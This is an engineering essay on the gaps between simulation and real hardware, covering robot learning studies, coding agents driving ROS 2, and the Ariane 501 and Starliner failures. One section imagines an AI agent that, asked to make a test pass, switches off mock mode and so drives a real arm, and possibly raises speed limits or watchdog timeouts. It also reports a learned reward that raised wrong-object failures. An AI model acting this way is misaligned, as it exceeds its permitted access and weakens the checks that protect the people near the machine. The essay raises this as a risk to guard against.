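When a humanoid lands or crouches, its knees bend while their motors push against the motion. The motors are braking, and they have to absorb power equal to the torque multiplied by the joint's speed. A simulator may cap the torque at the motor's limit and continue, since it has no drive electronics or battery to overload.

In *OmniXtreme* (2026), a study of very dynamic humanoid motion, the braking load during some hard landings tripped the real robot's protection against excess motor current, excess power or low battery voltage. The same motions ran reliably in simulation. They also passed when the developers moved the policy to a second simulator, a check that helps only if the second simulator models what the first left out.

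Hu and colleagues adopted a remedy from that study. To keep their policy from exploiting the simulator's torque cap and then tripping the real overcurrent protection, they subtract a penalty from the reward for each knee:

penalty = 10 × (max(0, *P* − 150) / 500)²

Here *P* is the braking power in watts. The penalty is zero up to 150 W, 2.5 at 400 W and 10 at 650 W. The six terms that reward the robot for following its planned motion add up to at most 6, so the penalty for a knee that brakes at 650 W is larger than the reward for perfect tracking.

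If the robot's 37.6 kg sank 40 cm in half a second and the knees absorbed all the energy, each knee would brake at about 147 W on average, just inside the free allowance. Sinking the same distance in a quarter of a second would double that to about 295 W per knee. In a simulator that only caps torque, the quick crouch may look as good as the slow one.

Hu and colleagues report no comparison with and without the penalty, so how much it contributed to their results is unknown. The reasons for using it are the trips seen on the *OmniXtreme* robot and that a knee must still hold the robot up after its drive reaches a limit.

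### Ideal wheels and limited ones

A wheeled robot gives a cleaner measurement of the effects that an idealised motor model can hide. In *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026), Zaim, Daniel and colleagues trained policies to park a robot of about 100 kg that steers with both its front and rear wheels. Each policy had to bring the robot within 15 or 10 cm of a target position and within 10 degrees of the target heading.

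The researchers trained the policies in PyBullet, a fast simulator in which the wheels followed commands almost instantly. They tested them in Gazebo, where the simulated robot ran the manufacturer's low-level control software, with its acceleration limits and delays. They added limits on steering acceleration to PyBullet for a second policy, and for a third they also halved the command rate.

| Motor model in training | PyBullet, 15 cm | PyBullet, 10 cm | Gazebo, 15 cm | Gazebo, 10 cm |
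|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, 40 commands a second | 100% | 98% | 45% | 25% |
| Acceleration limits, 40 commands a second | 96% | 78% | 92% | 69% |
| Acceleration limits, 20 commands a second | 94% | 69% | 74% | 47% |

A team that chose between the first two policies by their PyBullet scores would have picked the wrong one. At the 10 cm tolerance, the policy trained with ideal wheels scored 20 points higher than the other in PyBullet but 44 points lower in Gazebo. The other policy's lower PyBullet score probably reflects a harder simulator more than a worse policy, since wheels that take time to turn make parking harder for any controller.

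Zaim and colleagues also ran the policy with acceleration limits on the physical robot without further tuning, and it parked after two corrective manoeuvres, as it had in both simulators. They give no success rate for the physical robot, so the figures measure only the gap between the two simulators. The gap between either simulator and the robot could be larger or smaller.

### When simulation and the robot agree

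Tests of the same humanoid whose knees needed the braking penalty provide the best evidence against a general distrust of simulated training. Hu and colleagues tested six skills, such as sitting on a chair and crawling under a table, in six real environments not used in training. The robot succeeded in 91% of 360 trials, matching the average in simulation. The two rates differed by at most 6 percentage points for any skill, and crouching went slightly better on the real robot.

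This agreement took a lot of measurement. Ready-made models of the G1 left out its battery and drive delay, and underestimated the inertia of its hip motors. On the real robot, the motors delivered only 78 to 90% of the commanded stiffness, with a loop delay of 25 to 30 ms. Correcting the model using recorded movements cut its error in predicting joint motion on new recordings by 62%. The researchers then varied these properties at random during training so that the policy could not depend on exact values.

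Some faults appeared only on the real robot. A policy trained on rigid floors did poorly on thick carpet, where the feet sank by 1 to 2 cm and the robot shuffled continuously, as if it were tipping over. Total simulated reward predicted the real robot's stability poorly, and a penalty on abrupt changes of command predicted it much better. Hu and colleagues give no figures for that comparison, but the finding fits the wheeled robot's results.

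The 91% success rate also leaves out how hard the robot pressed on anything, because a trial counted as a success if the robot finished the task without falling or getting stuck. About 31 of the 360 trials failed, which matters a good deal when someone is standing next to a 37.6 kg robot.

Training directly on a physical robot avoids simulator errors. *The Open Ant* (2026) presents a small legged robot for this purpose and describes an early simulated policy that earned a high reward for behaviour its developers could not reproduce on the machine. Learning on the robot solved that problem, but the robot gradually wore holes in its feet. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that can learn for weeks without human help, protected by a reflex that responds to high motor current. Switching between two nearly identical robot bodies still measurably changed performance, so a policy that worked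 on one needs to be checked on the other.

### A moved camera and a late command

A policy that takes camera images as input often computes for much longer than an ordinary controller, which adds delay to the control loop. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, measured the combined effect of this delay and a camera that has moved from its position in training. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each computation produces 50 commands, enough for 2.5 seconds, and a new computation begins after every 10 commands. In each of ten simulated tasks, the arm had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate.

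The researchers turned the main camera around the table by 0, 30, 45 or 60 degrees and set the delay to 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 ms. Each of the 20 combinations used the same 200 episodes, with the same starting positions and random numbers, for a total of 4,000 episodes. The simulator normally pauses while the model computes, so to imitate delay they had the robot continue with its old commands until the new ones were due.

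An episode counted as a violation if the robot moved an object that was not part of the task by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons. Objects that supported the bowl or plate at the start were exempt. The researchers fixed both limits before the main runs, setting the force limit at 1.5 times the highest force in preliminary runs with the normal view and no delay.

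| Camera shift | Violations, no delay | 200 ms | 400 ms | Interaction at 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% | – |
| 30° | 7.5% | 8.0% | 17.5% | +6.5 points |
| 45° | 6.0% | 13.5% | 35.5% | +26.0 points |
| 60° | 21.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% | +33.5 points |

In the normal view, a delay of 400 ms added 3.5 points to the violation rate. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, it added 37. To express the difference, let *R*(*E*, *C*) be the violation rate with camera shift *E* and delay *C*, where 0 means no shift or no delay. The interaction is

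*I* = *R*(*E*, *C*) − *R*(*E*, 0) − *R*(0, *C*) + *R*(0, 0)

and for the worst combination

*I* = 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 points

with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. Somebody who tested the camera and the delay separately and added the effects would have expected violations in 25% of episodes. The delay need not be exotic, either. One computation took 221 ms on a consumer graphics card, and a delay of 200 ms already gave an interaction of 16.5 points at 60 degrees.

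The interaction arises partly because harm has a threshold. Suppose the bench arm carries parts past a cup, with a clearance that varies from job to job between 0 and 10 cm. Narrow clearances are rare, so the share of jobs with a clearance below *u* cm is (*u*/10)². A camera error that moves the path 3 cm toward the cup makes the arm knock the cup in 9% of jobs, and a delay that moves the path by the same amount would, alone, do the same. Together they move the path 6 cm and make the arm knock the cup in 36% of jobs, twice the sum of the separate rates. The second 3 cm adds more collisions than the first because clearances between 3 and 6 cm are more common than clearances below 3 cm.

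In Liu and Thapa Magar's general form of the condition, the share of episodes with too little margin must rise more and more steeply as the errors grow. This condition can fail. If each error in the example were 8 cm, each alone would knock the cup in 64% of jobs, but the two together could not exceed 100%, so their interaction would be −28 points. Combined risks therefore exceed the sum mainly while each risk on its own still looks acceptable, which is when a team is most likely to approve it.

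In one episode, the arm completed the task safely with either the delay or the turned camera alone. With both, it swept across the table, knocked a bowl that was not part of the task 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons of force. When the camera was turned 60 degrees, the share of failed episodes that included a violation also rose, from 44% without delay to 62% with a 400 ms delay. The pattern did not hold at 30 degrees.

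Erratic commands gave only partial warning of the harm from delay. As the camera moved, successive batches of commands disagreed more, and delay did the most harm in the views with the most disagreement. Within a single view, however, disagreement did not predict which episodes a delay would spoil. A monitor that checks only for erratic commands would probably miss many of these episodes.

This is strong evidence about a narrow case. Liu and Thapa Magar tested one policy on one set of tasks with one pair of conditions, emulated a constant delay and used no physical robot. The data used to adapt π0.5 to these tasks had a fixed camera and no delay, and the policy ran without any known method of compensating for delay. At 30 degrees no interaction was clearly different from zero, so the results don't justify alarm about a slightly moved camera. They do support testing a policy on the computer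 that will run it, with the camera in the position it will have in use.

### Delay on physical robots

Physical measurements suggest that computing time is only part of the delay between what a robot's camera captures and how the robot responds. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports 61.6 ms for the model on one robot, about 50 ms between the capture of an image and its arrival in the program, and 15 ms between a command and the movement. If these delays simply add, the robot acts on an image about 127 ms old, and the model accounts for just under half of that time.

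Delay can also reduce success when the view is normal. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a trial in which a real Franka arm put a toy bear into a box. With VLASH, an existing method of compensating for delay, the arm succeeded in all ten attempts when the target was stationary and in nine of ten when it moved. An extra 400 ms of delay reduced these to six and three. The drop with a stationary target was larger than Liu and Thapa Magar found in a stationary scene. The paper's own method runs the vision and movement parts of the model at the robot and only the large middle part remotely. With this method, the arm still succeeded in nine of ten attempts in both conditions.

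VLASH's failures rose by 40 percentage points with the still target and by 60 with the moving one, so the interaction formula gives 20 points. This is in the same direction as the simulated study's result, but it amounts to two attempts out of ten, and nobody counted unsafe contacts.

Other physical results show little effect from delay. *vla.cpp* (2026) ran the same model on a real UR10e arm with several computing set-ups of different speeds, and the arm succeeded in 12 to 15 of 20 episodes with each. However, one type of failure occurred with every set-up, which made the success count less sensitive to delay.

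A robot can complete a task while pushing harder than it should, and a success rate alone doesn't show this. In the USB and plug insertion trials in *ForceDelta-VLA* (2026), an extra 200 ms of delay reduced the success rate by 15 percentage points. Among the trials that still succeeded, the average peak force rose by 3.7 newtons in one task and 9.6 newtons in the other.

A slow policy can make the robot act on an old picture or wait. *VLALagBench* (2026), which checks its simulated findings on real robots, treats these as separate ways for slow computation to affect a task. Waiting is often acceptable for an arm above a table, but a humanoid cannot simply stop in the middle of a step. Hu and colleagues therefore compute each new plan while the robot follows the old one, and they train the model to continue smoothly from movements already under way. In simulated sitting trials, removing that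 continuity cut the success rate from 84% to 24%. Their simulations ran in real time and so included the planning delay, which may partly explain why the simulated and physical results agree so well.

### Agents that write their own control programs

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs in a computer's terminal. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents direct access to ROS 2, along with documentation and six small sample tools. An agent using Claude Opus 5 completed 99.0% of 700 trials on one benchmark, 87.0% of 800 on another and 39.4% of 500 household tasks on a third. It had no training on robot demonstrations. In about 96% of the episodes on the first two benchmarks, it wrote its own programs to send motion commands, and in about half it wrote programs that used sensor readings to adjust or stop a movement.

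All of this took place in a simulation whose clock stopped while the agent was thinking. According to the documentation, "waiting wall-clock time changes nothing". Relying on that advice with a physical machine could be dangerous. One example in the documentation moves the hand downwards at 5 cm/s for about a second, after which the agent should check the sensors. In the simulator, the hand stays still while the agent thinks. If a real driver kept applying the last speed command while the agent thought for 20 seconds, it could drive the hand down another metre. A watchdog should stop the hand long before that, but a simulation with a paused clock cannot show whether the watchdog works.

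The agent also made mistakes that would matter on a real arm. Chu and colleagues examined 413 failed episodes and attributed 100 to the agent's own errors, including 46 control errors. In one type, the program switched between two joint arrangements that reach similar positions, and the hand moved below table level. In another, the agent measured a hammer handle as 30 mm wide, then commanded each finger to close to 8 mm, a total opening of 16 mm. When the robot's other arm let go, the hammer shot out of the gripper and fell to the floor. The documentation included a warning that squeezing too far could eject an object.

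A high success rate does not rule out such events, because the benchmarks do not measure them. A trial counted as a success if the goal was met at any moment, even if the robot later undid it. In one successful trial, the agent's first grasp missed a ketchup bottle and knocked it over. The agent then measured the fallen bottle's position, picked it up and placed it in the basket. The recovery was impressive problem-solving, but knocking over a bottle of acid would have been an accident. Even Liu and Thapa Magar's definition would not necessarily count the knocked-over bottle, since it was the object the robot was supposed to move.

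Failure is an equally poor measure of danger. In 14 episodes the agent failed in a way that would not have hurt anyone. It opened a drawer by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the benchmark required more than 140 mm.

In the bowl-and-plate study, success was a better guide to safety, since only 0.5 to 5% of episodes in each combination were both successful and unsafe. But training can weaken the link between success and safety. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a policy on a drawer task with a reward from a learned model that judged images. In all five training runs, both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures rose. With a reward based on the simulator's record of the task, success rose at least as much and wrong-object failures did not change. A team that tracked only success would have seen improvement with either reward.

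Chu and colleagues write that "Task success does not establish safe execution" and call for limits and stops that do not depend on the agent's programs. To assess safety, testers need to record contact forces, speeds, distances to people and unintended movements in every trial, including the successful ones.

### When the agent can choose the backend

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the agent could access the robot's ROS 2 interfaces but not the simulator's code, and it did not choose what received its commands. No experiment described here gave an agent that choice. The concern remains because an agent that can edit a launch file can change `use_mock_hardware` from `true` to `false` as easily as any other setting.

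An AI agent might enable hardware during a routine software task. Suppose a test fails only because the Universal Robots driver's mock mode cannot confirm a change to an output pin, and a developer asks an agent to make the test pass. The agent reads the driver's documentation, learns that the function needs real hardware and changes the flag to turn mock mode off. If the configuration also contains the address of a real arm, the agent has connected the program to that arm while doing what the developer asked, and perhaps nobody has checked who is standing beside it.

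An agent may also be wrong about which backend is already active. In their experiments, Chu and colleagues told the agent in its opening prompt that it was working on "a robot's onboard computer" and should continue until the task was "physically done", although everything was simulated. The agent had some clues, since other documents in its workspace mentioned simulated time. But if developers describe simulations as real robots, an agent cannot reliably tell from such a description when the robot is real. Trial and error, which recovered the ketchup bottle, is a sensible method only in simulation.

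Earlier evidence also loses much of its value when an agent writes a new program for each task. The NASA criterion requires the verified program to be identical to the one that runs. Developers can check this for a learned policy by freezing it and comparing the files, but there is no earlier verified version of a newly written program to compare. If the agent can also edit the driver's configuration, it may be able to raise a speed limit or lengthen a watchdog's timeout, so limits stored there are no longer independent of the software they are meant to restrain.

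Switching from hardware to a stub can also be unsafe. The real arm stops receiving commands, perhaps while holding a part overhead, and the stub's feedback does not show this.

The agent should therefore not have permission to select the backend, and the selection should be stored where the agent's programs cannot change it. A separate account on the same computer is weak protection if the agent can obtain administrator rights. A separate computer with no network route to the arm is much stronger protection. An agent may need to restart a driver after a lost connection, and calling a person each time would be slow. The agent can be allowed to restart an approved driver without being allowed to choose a different one, but the restart still needs a check that the first command matches the measured position.

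Apple's humanoid robot uses an AI model in a more restricted way. A language model that can interpret images selects from 11 named subtasks, such as sitting or pushing a box, and must answer in a fixed format. It does not write motor commands. The same processes run in simulation and on the physical robot, except for the program that controls the joints and the source of the camera images. None of the model's subtasks can change either of these. The robot completed 70% of 30 physical trials that combined two or three subtasks.

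Such restrictions make agents somewhat less capable. On a task that involved fitting a nut onto a peg, Chu and colleagues' agent succeeded every time, while earlier agents, which used older models and ready-made functions, succeeded 0 to 9% of the time. Direct access to a force sensor helped the agent because it could check the force after each short movement. The agent needed access to sensors and motion commands to achieve this, but it did not need to decide whether those commands went to a simulator or a real arm.

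## Two failures that a simulated component concealed: Ariane 501 and Starliner

Engineers can know which component in a test is simulated and still misjudge what the test leaves out. This happened before the first flights of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019. Both projects had experienced staff and long test programmes, but each used software in place of a piece of equipment with its own computer, in a test that could have revealed a dangerous fault if the real equipment had been included.

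### The loss of Ariane 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, on flight 501. The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The unit sent its results to the rocket's main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to steer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran as a spare that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed.

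The design came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the independent inquiry board, traces the loss to the unit's alignment function, which before lift-off worked out which way was down and which way was north. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, and it ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

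The alignment function calculated the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The board's report gives no values for the horizontal bias, but if it grew in proportion to velocity, a reading of 7,000 on Ariane 4 would have become 35,000 on Ariane 5, which is above the limit. In that case, an engineer looking at Ariane 4 data would have seen almost four fifths of the positive range unused.

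The conversion failed in the spare unit 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, or about 30 seconds after lift-off. The code had no protection against this error, so the unit reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any software exception. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and began to break up about 39 seconds after ignition, which triggered its self-destruct system.

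Both units were, in the board's words, "still healthy" when they switched themselves off. Shutting down is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, because the spare probably does not have the same fault. But both units ran the same program, with the same design error, so the spare offered no protection. Shutting down was also a poor safe state for a device that the rocket needed to steer and could not restart in flight. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates.

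### What was real in the Ariane tests

The supplier tested the real inertial unit rigorously and in environmental conditions harsher than expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran it through the countdown, timing and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against.

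Another laboratory, the project's Functional Simulation Facility, did simulate the trajectory. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations, in which the main computer's steering commands changed the rocket's simulated motion, and that motion changed the computer's next readings. The runs covered the planned flight, flights in worse conditions and equipment failures. Many pieces of equipment were real, but specially written software modules replaced both inertial units. Engineers used the real unit in some open-loop tests, which, as the board understood it, checked only electrical connections and basic communication.

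The fault could occur only when the unit's actual software ran with the motion of Ariane 5, and no test before the flight combined the two. After the accident, investigators ran the software on a computer with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

### The decision of 1992

The original test plan included the real units. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's large accelerations in all three directions, but Lions describes two ways around this. Engineers could have mounted the unit on a motorised table to turn its real gyroscopes, and simulated only the accelerometers' output. This would have been accurate but quite expensive. Or they could have simulated the output of both, which would have been cheaper but only as accurate as the simulation. Either method would have exercised all of the unit's software and much of its electronics.

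The project chose the cheaper method, then in 1992 decided to leave the real units out altogether. It gave four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by their own equipment tests.
- The electronics that generated the test signals could not match the precision that the navigation software needed.
- Engineers could simulate failures with a model but not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

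The board considered these arguments "technically valid". But a system test also has to establish whether the whole system works for its particular job, and the board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

The arguments about precision and failures are good reasons to have a model, but they do not rule out running other tests on the real unit. Only the claim that the units were already qualified could justify never including them, and the equipment tests did not support that claim for Ariane 5's trajectory. The board's general rule was that a simulator may replace equipment only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out. For Ariane 5, that check would have included establishing whether any earlier test had exposed the real unit to the rocket's flight conditions.

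The board found that including the units in the system simulations "could" have revealed the failure. It was more certain that an equipment test would have exposed the fault, using simulated accelerations and a turntable that followed the predicted flight.

### Reasoning that outside reviewers could not easily find

The developers had looked for errors of this kind. Their analysis identified seven variables that might cause an error, but they protected only four because they wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal bias, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check.

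Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to this decision, so it was not one programmer's oversight, but the board found no direct justification for it in the source code. Given the amount of documentation, the board concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". A reviewer could see that a conversion was unprotected but could not easily find the assumption that its safety depended on. A comment such as "horizontal bias stays below 32,767 on Ariane 4 trajectories" would have given the Ariane 5 team a specific claim to check.

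ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists 14 measures. The one on testing calls for a facility with "as much real equipment as technically feasible", realistic input data and complete closed-loop tests before any mission. Others call for including trajectory data in specifications, giving justification documents the same attention as code, and having outside reviewers judge the substance of arguments rather than just confirm that the required checks were made. These measures belong together because testing the real unit with the wrong trajectory will miss the fault, as the equipment tests did.

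### Starliner's two thruster maps

Boeing launched Starliner without a crew on 20 December 2019 for a test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule had copied the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, so its clock was wrong by 11 hours and it missed the engine firing that should have put it into orbit. Ground controllers recovered the flight, but the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station. Engineers then searched the rest of the software for mistakes before bringing the capsule back to Earth.

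Starliner has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which carries thrusters and burns up in the atmosphere. While the two are joined, the crew module's computers command the service module's thrusters. After they separate, a propulsion controller on the service module takes over and moves it away from the crew module. The software uses a "jet map" to identify the thrusters and their valves, and it needs a different map after separation, or the controller fires the wrong thrusters.

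Boeing had adapted the propulsion controller from another programme. The controller's interface control documents, which define how connected parts must work together, covered only the map for the joined spacecraft, SpaceNews reported from a briefing by John Mulholland, Boeing's Starliner manager. The software therefore used the same map before and after separation, according to The Space Review's *Starliner software setback*.

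The service module could therefore have bumped into the crew module and damaged its heat shield. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel warned of a potential "catastrophic spacecraft failure". According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing Software Errors Could Have Doomed Starliner's Uncrewed Test Flight*, Boeing objected that nobody could know the outcome, since it depended on how hard the modules hit, and NASA said that either software error could have caused the loss of the spacecraft.

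Boeing ran the qualification test for this part of the software with an emulator in place of the real controller, which was in New Mexico for a hot-fire test (a ground firing of the thrusters). The test with the emulator did not reveal the missing map. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the separation sequence with it, found the fault the night before landing and sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before touchdown. The modules separated safely.

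This is good evidence that the real controller could reveal the fault, but the two tests also differed in that engineers were searching for mistakes during the flight because the clock had just failed. Jim Chilton, who led Boeing's space and launch business, doubted that they would have found this one if the clock had not failed. But Mulholland said that complete tests with actual flight equipment would have caught both errors before launch, according to an Associated Press report in the Press Herald.

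### Two accounts of the emulator

Reports of Mulholland's briefing differ on what was wrong with the emulator. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* quotes him as saying "we had an incorrect emulator" that lacked the correct map. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing admits it failed to test the Starliner spacecraft adequately* (2020) reports that it had the wrong thruster configuration. NASASpaceflight (2020) adds that the emulator came from other Boeing programmes and that nobody had updated it for Starliner. SpaceNews reports only that the emulator did not let engineers identify the missing map. That could also be true of an emulator configured as intended but too simple to show the problem.

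The accounts also conflict about whether the real controller already held the correct map. NASASpaceflight reports that it did. In the other accounts, its software lacked the second map, which is why the capsule needed a patch. Perhaps the laboratory unit and the one in orbit had different software. Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner* notes that the full list of corrective actions is proprietary, so outsiders cannot settle this.

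The difference affects what would have prevented the mistake. If the emulator's configuration was outdated, engineers could easily have found the problem by comparing its settings with a correct list of Starliner's thrusters and valves. If the emulator could not represent the change of maps, its settings might have looked correct. Engineers would then have needed the real controller, or at least a list of the functions the emulator lacked, like the one the Universal Robots driver's maintainers publish for their mock mode. A team that doesn't know which problem it has should do both checks.

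### The 61 actions

A joint NASA and Boeing review team identified 61 corrective and preventive actions for the clock and thruster errors. NASA groups them into code corrections, systems engineering, software testing and product integrity. The testing actions include using emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". This aim is reasonable but hard to check in advance, because nobody can say how similar an emulator must be to reveal a fault that nobody has thought of.

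Two other measures are easier to verify. NASA committed to reviewing the interface control documents and identifying the definitive data source for each connection, which directly addresses the missing map. Boeing also decided that each test definition must list exactly which hardware must be in the laboratory. Under that rule, the qualification test could not have run without the controller unless somebody changed the definition.

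The number of recommendations later rose to 80. SpaceNews reported in July 2020 that the review team had added 19 about communication problems during the flight. According to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020), 21 of the 80 concerned testing and simulation. They included a complete "run for record" test before each flight, with as much flight hardware as possible.

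Starliner's later history provides little evidence about whether these measures worked. According to NASA, an investigation of its 2024 crewed flight, completed in November 2025, found a combination of hardware failures, "qualification gaps", leadership mistakes and cultural problems. The hardware failures are not evidence against better emulators, but the investigation's findings suggest that important gaps in testing remained after the software review.

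### The tests side by side

| Test | What was real | What was simulated or missing | Fault revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane: equipment tests | The inertial unit and its software | Ariane 5's countdown, timing and trajectory | No |
| Ariane: closed-loop simulations | Many items of equipment | Both inertial units, the rocket's motion | No |
| Ariane: simulation after the accident | The unit's software, the recorded trajectory | The rest of the environment | Yes |
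| Starliner: launch test with the rocket | Avionics boxes with flight software | Everything after separation from the rocket | No (clock error) |
| Starliner: qualification of the separation software | The software under test | The propulsion controller | No (map error) |
| Starliner: repeat during the flight | The propulsion controller | The spacecraft in orbit | Yes (map error) |

Starliner's launch test shows the risk of relying on real hardware alone. Aerospace America reports that Boeing sent real avionics boxes to Denver, where the rocket's maker tested how they worked with the rocket. The test ended when the capsule separated, before the engine firing that the clock error would have prevented. Mulholland said that running the test a few minutes longer would have revealed the mistake. The engineers had been checking whether the two vehicles could communicate, and they could, but the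 capsule was receiving the wrong time.

### Why a shared mistake passes every test

Suppose a signal of 1 closes the bench arm's gripper, but the documentation says that it opens the gripper. One developer, working from the document, writes a driver that sends 1 to open the gripper. Another, working from the same document, writes an emulator that reports "open" when it receives 1. Every test passes, but the first attempt to release a part on the real arm crushes the part. Using independent developers does not prevent this error because both rely on the same document.

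A short calculation shows how little the passed tests are worth as evidence about the document. Let *p* be the probability that it contains a particular mistake, and *q* the probability that a test passes despite that mistake. If the test always passes when the document is correct, the probability of a mistake after a pass is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 5%, the probability stays at 5% even after a thousand runs on an emulator written from the same document, because the emulator passes the mistake every time and *q* is 1. A test on the real gripper that would catch the mistake nine times in ten has a *q* of 0.1, and one pass lowers the probability to about 0.5%. The emulator is still useful for finding places where the driver departs from the document, and most programming errors are of that kind.

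Starliner fits this pattern closely if Boeing's engineers configured the emulator from the incomplete interface documents. If they reused one from another programme, it contained that programme's assumptions, and its agreement with the software was still no evidence that Starliner needed only one map.

The Ariane 501 inquiry board does not explain how programmers wrote the modules that replaced the inertial units in the simulations, but the modules evidently kept supplying readings at a point in the flight where the real software would have stopped. They represented what the units were supposed to do. The assumption that a unit proven on Ariane 4 would also work on Ariane 5 affected the requirements, the equipment tests and the decision to use the modules, so none of these could serve as a check on the others. The simulations included equipment failures, but the programme was concerned with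 random ones, in which the spare unit keeps working.

A stand-in can expose a mistake in the specification if some of its content comes from another source. An engineer could measure the real gripper's response to each signal and build the emulator from those measurements, or trace which valve feeds which thruster on the actual service module. However, measurements cover only the conditions under which they were taken, so recordings of the inertial unit on Ariane 4 flights would have shown it working perfectly.

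### Is complete hardware testing too much to ask?

Nobody can test every part of a machine together, under real conditions, before using it. Hardware arrives late or is needed elsewhere, and some conditions exist only in flight. Even a simulated Starliner mission from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Requiring all hardware in every test would therefore be an impractical lesson for most projects to draw from these two failures.

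In the Lions report, the Ariane board accepted that including all the equipment is sometimes physically impossible and that simulators are then a logical choice, provided earlier tests have covered the missing equipment. For the inertial units, though, it found that engineers could have included almost the entire system. In answer to the objection about precision, the board judged a less accurate test with the real unit "clearly better" than an accurate test without it, because analysis and computer simulation could establish the precision separately.

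Boeing already owned the controller it needed but would have had to wait for it to return from New Mexico. Mulholland said that the gaps in testing were "definitely not a matter of cost". But waiting takes time, and a manager whose programme is already late may prefer an emulator that is available immediately.

In some projects, the real parts cannot be connected before they are in use. In NASA's Artemis lunar programme, for example, spacecraft from different manufacturers will connect for the first time in space. For this programme, *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, proposes grading the equipment in each test from A, for flight hardware connected to flight hardware, to D, for commercial emulators on both sides. The team records every difference between the test and the flight as an exception and assesses how it might affect the crew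 and the mission. Gill and colleagues warn that approving an exception does not reduce the risk.

Their examples support using real hardware where possible. Before NASA launched the US laboratory module of the International Space Station, engineers ran its systems together under a realistic workload, and the main flight computers crashed. They crashed because developers had tested the software in a laboratory that simulated data traffic inaccurately. The developers corrected the software before launch. On the first Artemis mission, teams used high-fidelity laboratories and exchanged portable emulators, but many problems still appeared only when they assembled the actual systems at the launch site.

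Gill and colleagues go too far when they write that "any test is less costly than a failure realized later". The project pays for a test every time, but a failure may never happen. If *p* is the probability of a serious fault, *d* the chance that the test would find it and *L* the cost of discovering it in use, the test is worth paying for when its cost is below

*p* × *d* × *L*

Boeing set aside $410 million after Starliner's flight, largely for a possible second test flight, and this gives a rough value for *L*. With a 1% chance of a fault and an 80% chance of finding it, a test would be worth up to 0.01 × 0.8 × $410 million, or about $3.3 million. Waiting for one controller may well cost less than that. For a bench arm that could do $20,000 of damage, a test with the same probabilities would be worth at most $160, perhaps an hour or two of somebody's time. These estimates leave out injuries,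 which are the main reason to spend more.

Limited money should go first to components that are hard to imitate. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) describes Starliner's training simulator from the perspective of the flight directors who used it. They found the software in a power controller relatively easy to emulate, but the software in an inertial measurement unit can be nearly as complex as the flight computer's. Ariane's inertial units and Starliner's propulsion controller both had their own software and came from earlier products with different requirements. Components like these are poor candidates for simplified stand-ins. If the device is unavailable, engineers may be able to run its actual software on an ordinary computer with realistic inputs, which was enough to reproduce the Ariane failure.

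## Analysing the hazards before the hardware is enabled

For a machine that is about to get real actuators, it is better to start with the harm and work back to the commands and conditions that could cause it than to search the code for operations that might fail, as Ariane's developers did. This analysis needs no hardware, and a team that does it while the program still runs on a stub can change the design easily.

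### From the boundary to the remaining risk

Suppose the bench arm moves 2 kg metal parts from a tray to a fixture, carrying them 60 cm above the bench. Somebody refills the tray every ten minutes, and a developer works on a laptop at the other end of the bench.

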